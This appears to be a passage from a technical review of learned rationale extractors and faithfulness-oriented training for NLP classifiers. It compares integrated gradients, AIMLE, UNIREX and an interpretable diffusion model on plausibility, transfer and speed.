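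It needs few annotated highlights. With annotations for 0.5 per cent of the SST training set, about 35 sentences, AUPRC was still around 75. Chan and colleagues also asked five annotators to guess the model's prediction for 50 sentences. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time with the learned extractor's highlights and 72.0 per cent with integrated gradients from a model trained for both faithfulness and plausibility. With no highlights, they chose the correct label 92.0 per cent of the time. Although this compares their answers with the true label rather than the model's prediction, there is no evidence here that people needed highlights for such short sentences.

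*Refer* (2023) tries to train the extractor through the top-k% cut, which has no usable derivative, with an estimator called AIMLE. AIMLE adds random noise to the scores and compares the selection before and after a small shift in the direction that should reduce the loss. The difference replaces the missing derivative, so the extractor can learn from the task model's behaviour. Refer's best version beat earlier methods by 11 per cent on e-SNLI and 3 per cent on CoS-E. However, these gains are in the same kind of summary score that made L2E look better than it was. The score averages faithfulness with plausibility and task performance, so the gains don't show how much faithfulness improved.

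*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, from November 2025, tested whether human highlights can also improve the task model itself by training four small language models to direct their attention to highlighted words. Some classifiers improved, especially BERT on unfamiliar topics, but the gains were inconsistent across tasks and models. Highlights with good sufficiency scores were no more likely to help, so a developer can't use sufficiency to decide whether a set of highlights is worth training on.

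### What happens on unfamiliar data

In the transfer test described earlier, Chan and colleagues also measured how well their SST models performed on the new tasks. The table gives accuracy for the first two datasets and F1 for the others.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Trained with integrated gradients | Extractor with own encoder | Extractor with shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 92.5 | 83.9 | 92.4 | 86.6 |
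| Amazon | 91.1 | 77.9 | 89.4 | 81.8 |
| Stormfront | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| OffenseEval | 33.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 | 38.2 |
| SemEval2018 | 29.6 | 50.0 | 32.0 | 17.4 |

Training with integrated gradients lowered accuracy by less than one point on SST, but by 8.6 points on Yelp and 13.2 on Amazon. The spread between training runs was about 13 points on both Yelp and Amazon. A developer who checked accuracy only on SST would have missed this problem. The extractor with its own encoder largely avoided it.

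That extractor also kept its advantage in faithfulness, beating post hoc integrated gradients on both deletion scores on all five datasets, with a comprehensiveness of 0.140 to 0.265 and a sufficiency of 0.087 to 0.115. Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can transfer even when task performance doesn't, which is possible because a rationale can accurately explain a wrong answer. But the last three datasets are not about sentiment, which is all the model learned to judge, so the scores there show at most that its sentiment judgements still depended on the selected words.

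### Whether this explains the right model

One objection to these training methods is that they replace the model someone wanted to understand with another that is easier to explain. The two models may have similar accuracy and still use different evidence. The objection applies to all of the methods except L2E, which leaves the task model unchanged.

The usual reply is that people will use the new model, so it is the one that needs explaining. This is a good answer for a developer who hasn't released a model yet, provided the new model replaces the old one and still works on unfamiliar data. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a decision an existing model has already made.

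*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, goes further and argues that developers should build explanations into training from the start. The diffusion model Steerling-8B learned to fill in masked tokens, so it can use the mask as its reference input. For an attribution to be faithful, the paper requires that its scores predict the effect of changing the input and that the changed input resemble the model's training inputs.

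Training with masks meets the second requirement but not the first. Steerling-8B learned from whole words and masks, but integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of the two, so its attributions still need testing against the effect of masking tokens. On benchmarks, the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so designing a model for explanation from the start needn't ruin its performance.

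The UNIREX losses reward nearly the same quantities that the evaluation measures. High comprehensiveness after such training shows that the training worked and that the model now depends more on the selected words. It is weaker evidence that the rationale would pass a different test, such as finding a planted cue or beating random words when words are removed in another way.

### When to keep a fixed formula

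Chan and colleagues recommend a learned extractor when rationales should be both faithful and plausible and at least a few human highlights are available. If only faithfulness matters, their results favour keeping integrated gradients and training the task model to suit it, as long as the model stays accurate on new data.

Speed alone is seldom a reason to train an extractor, unless a system has to explain a large number of predictions. At the speeds measured on SST, 50-step integrated gradients takes about 16 minutes for 10,000 sentences and more than 26 hours for a million, while the learned extractor takes about 14 minutes for a million.

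A fixed formula is also better for finding mistakes in a finished model, because an extractor trained on human highlights tends to choose the words people expect. If the model relies on a director's name, the extractor may highlight "charming" instead.
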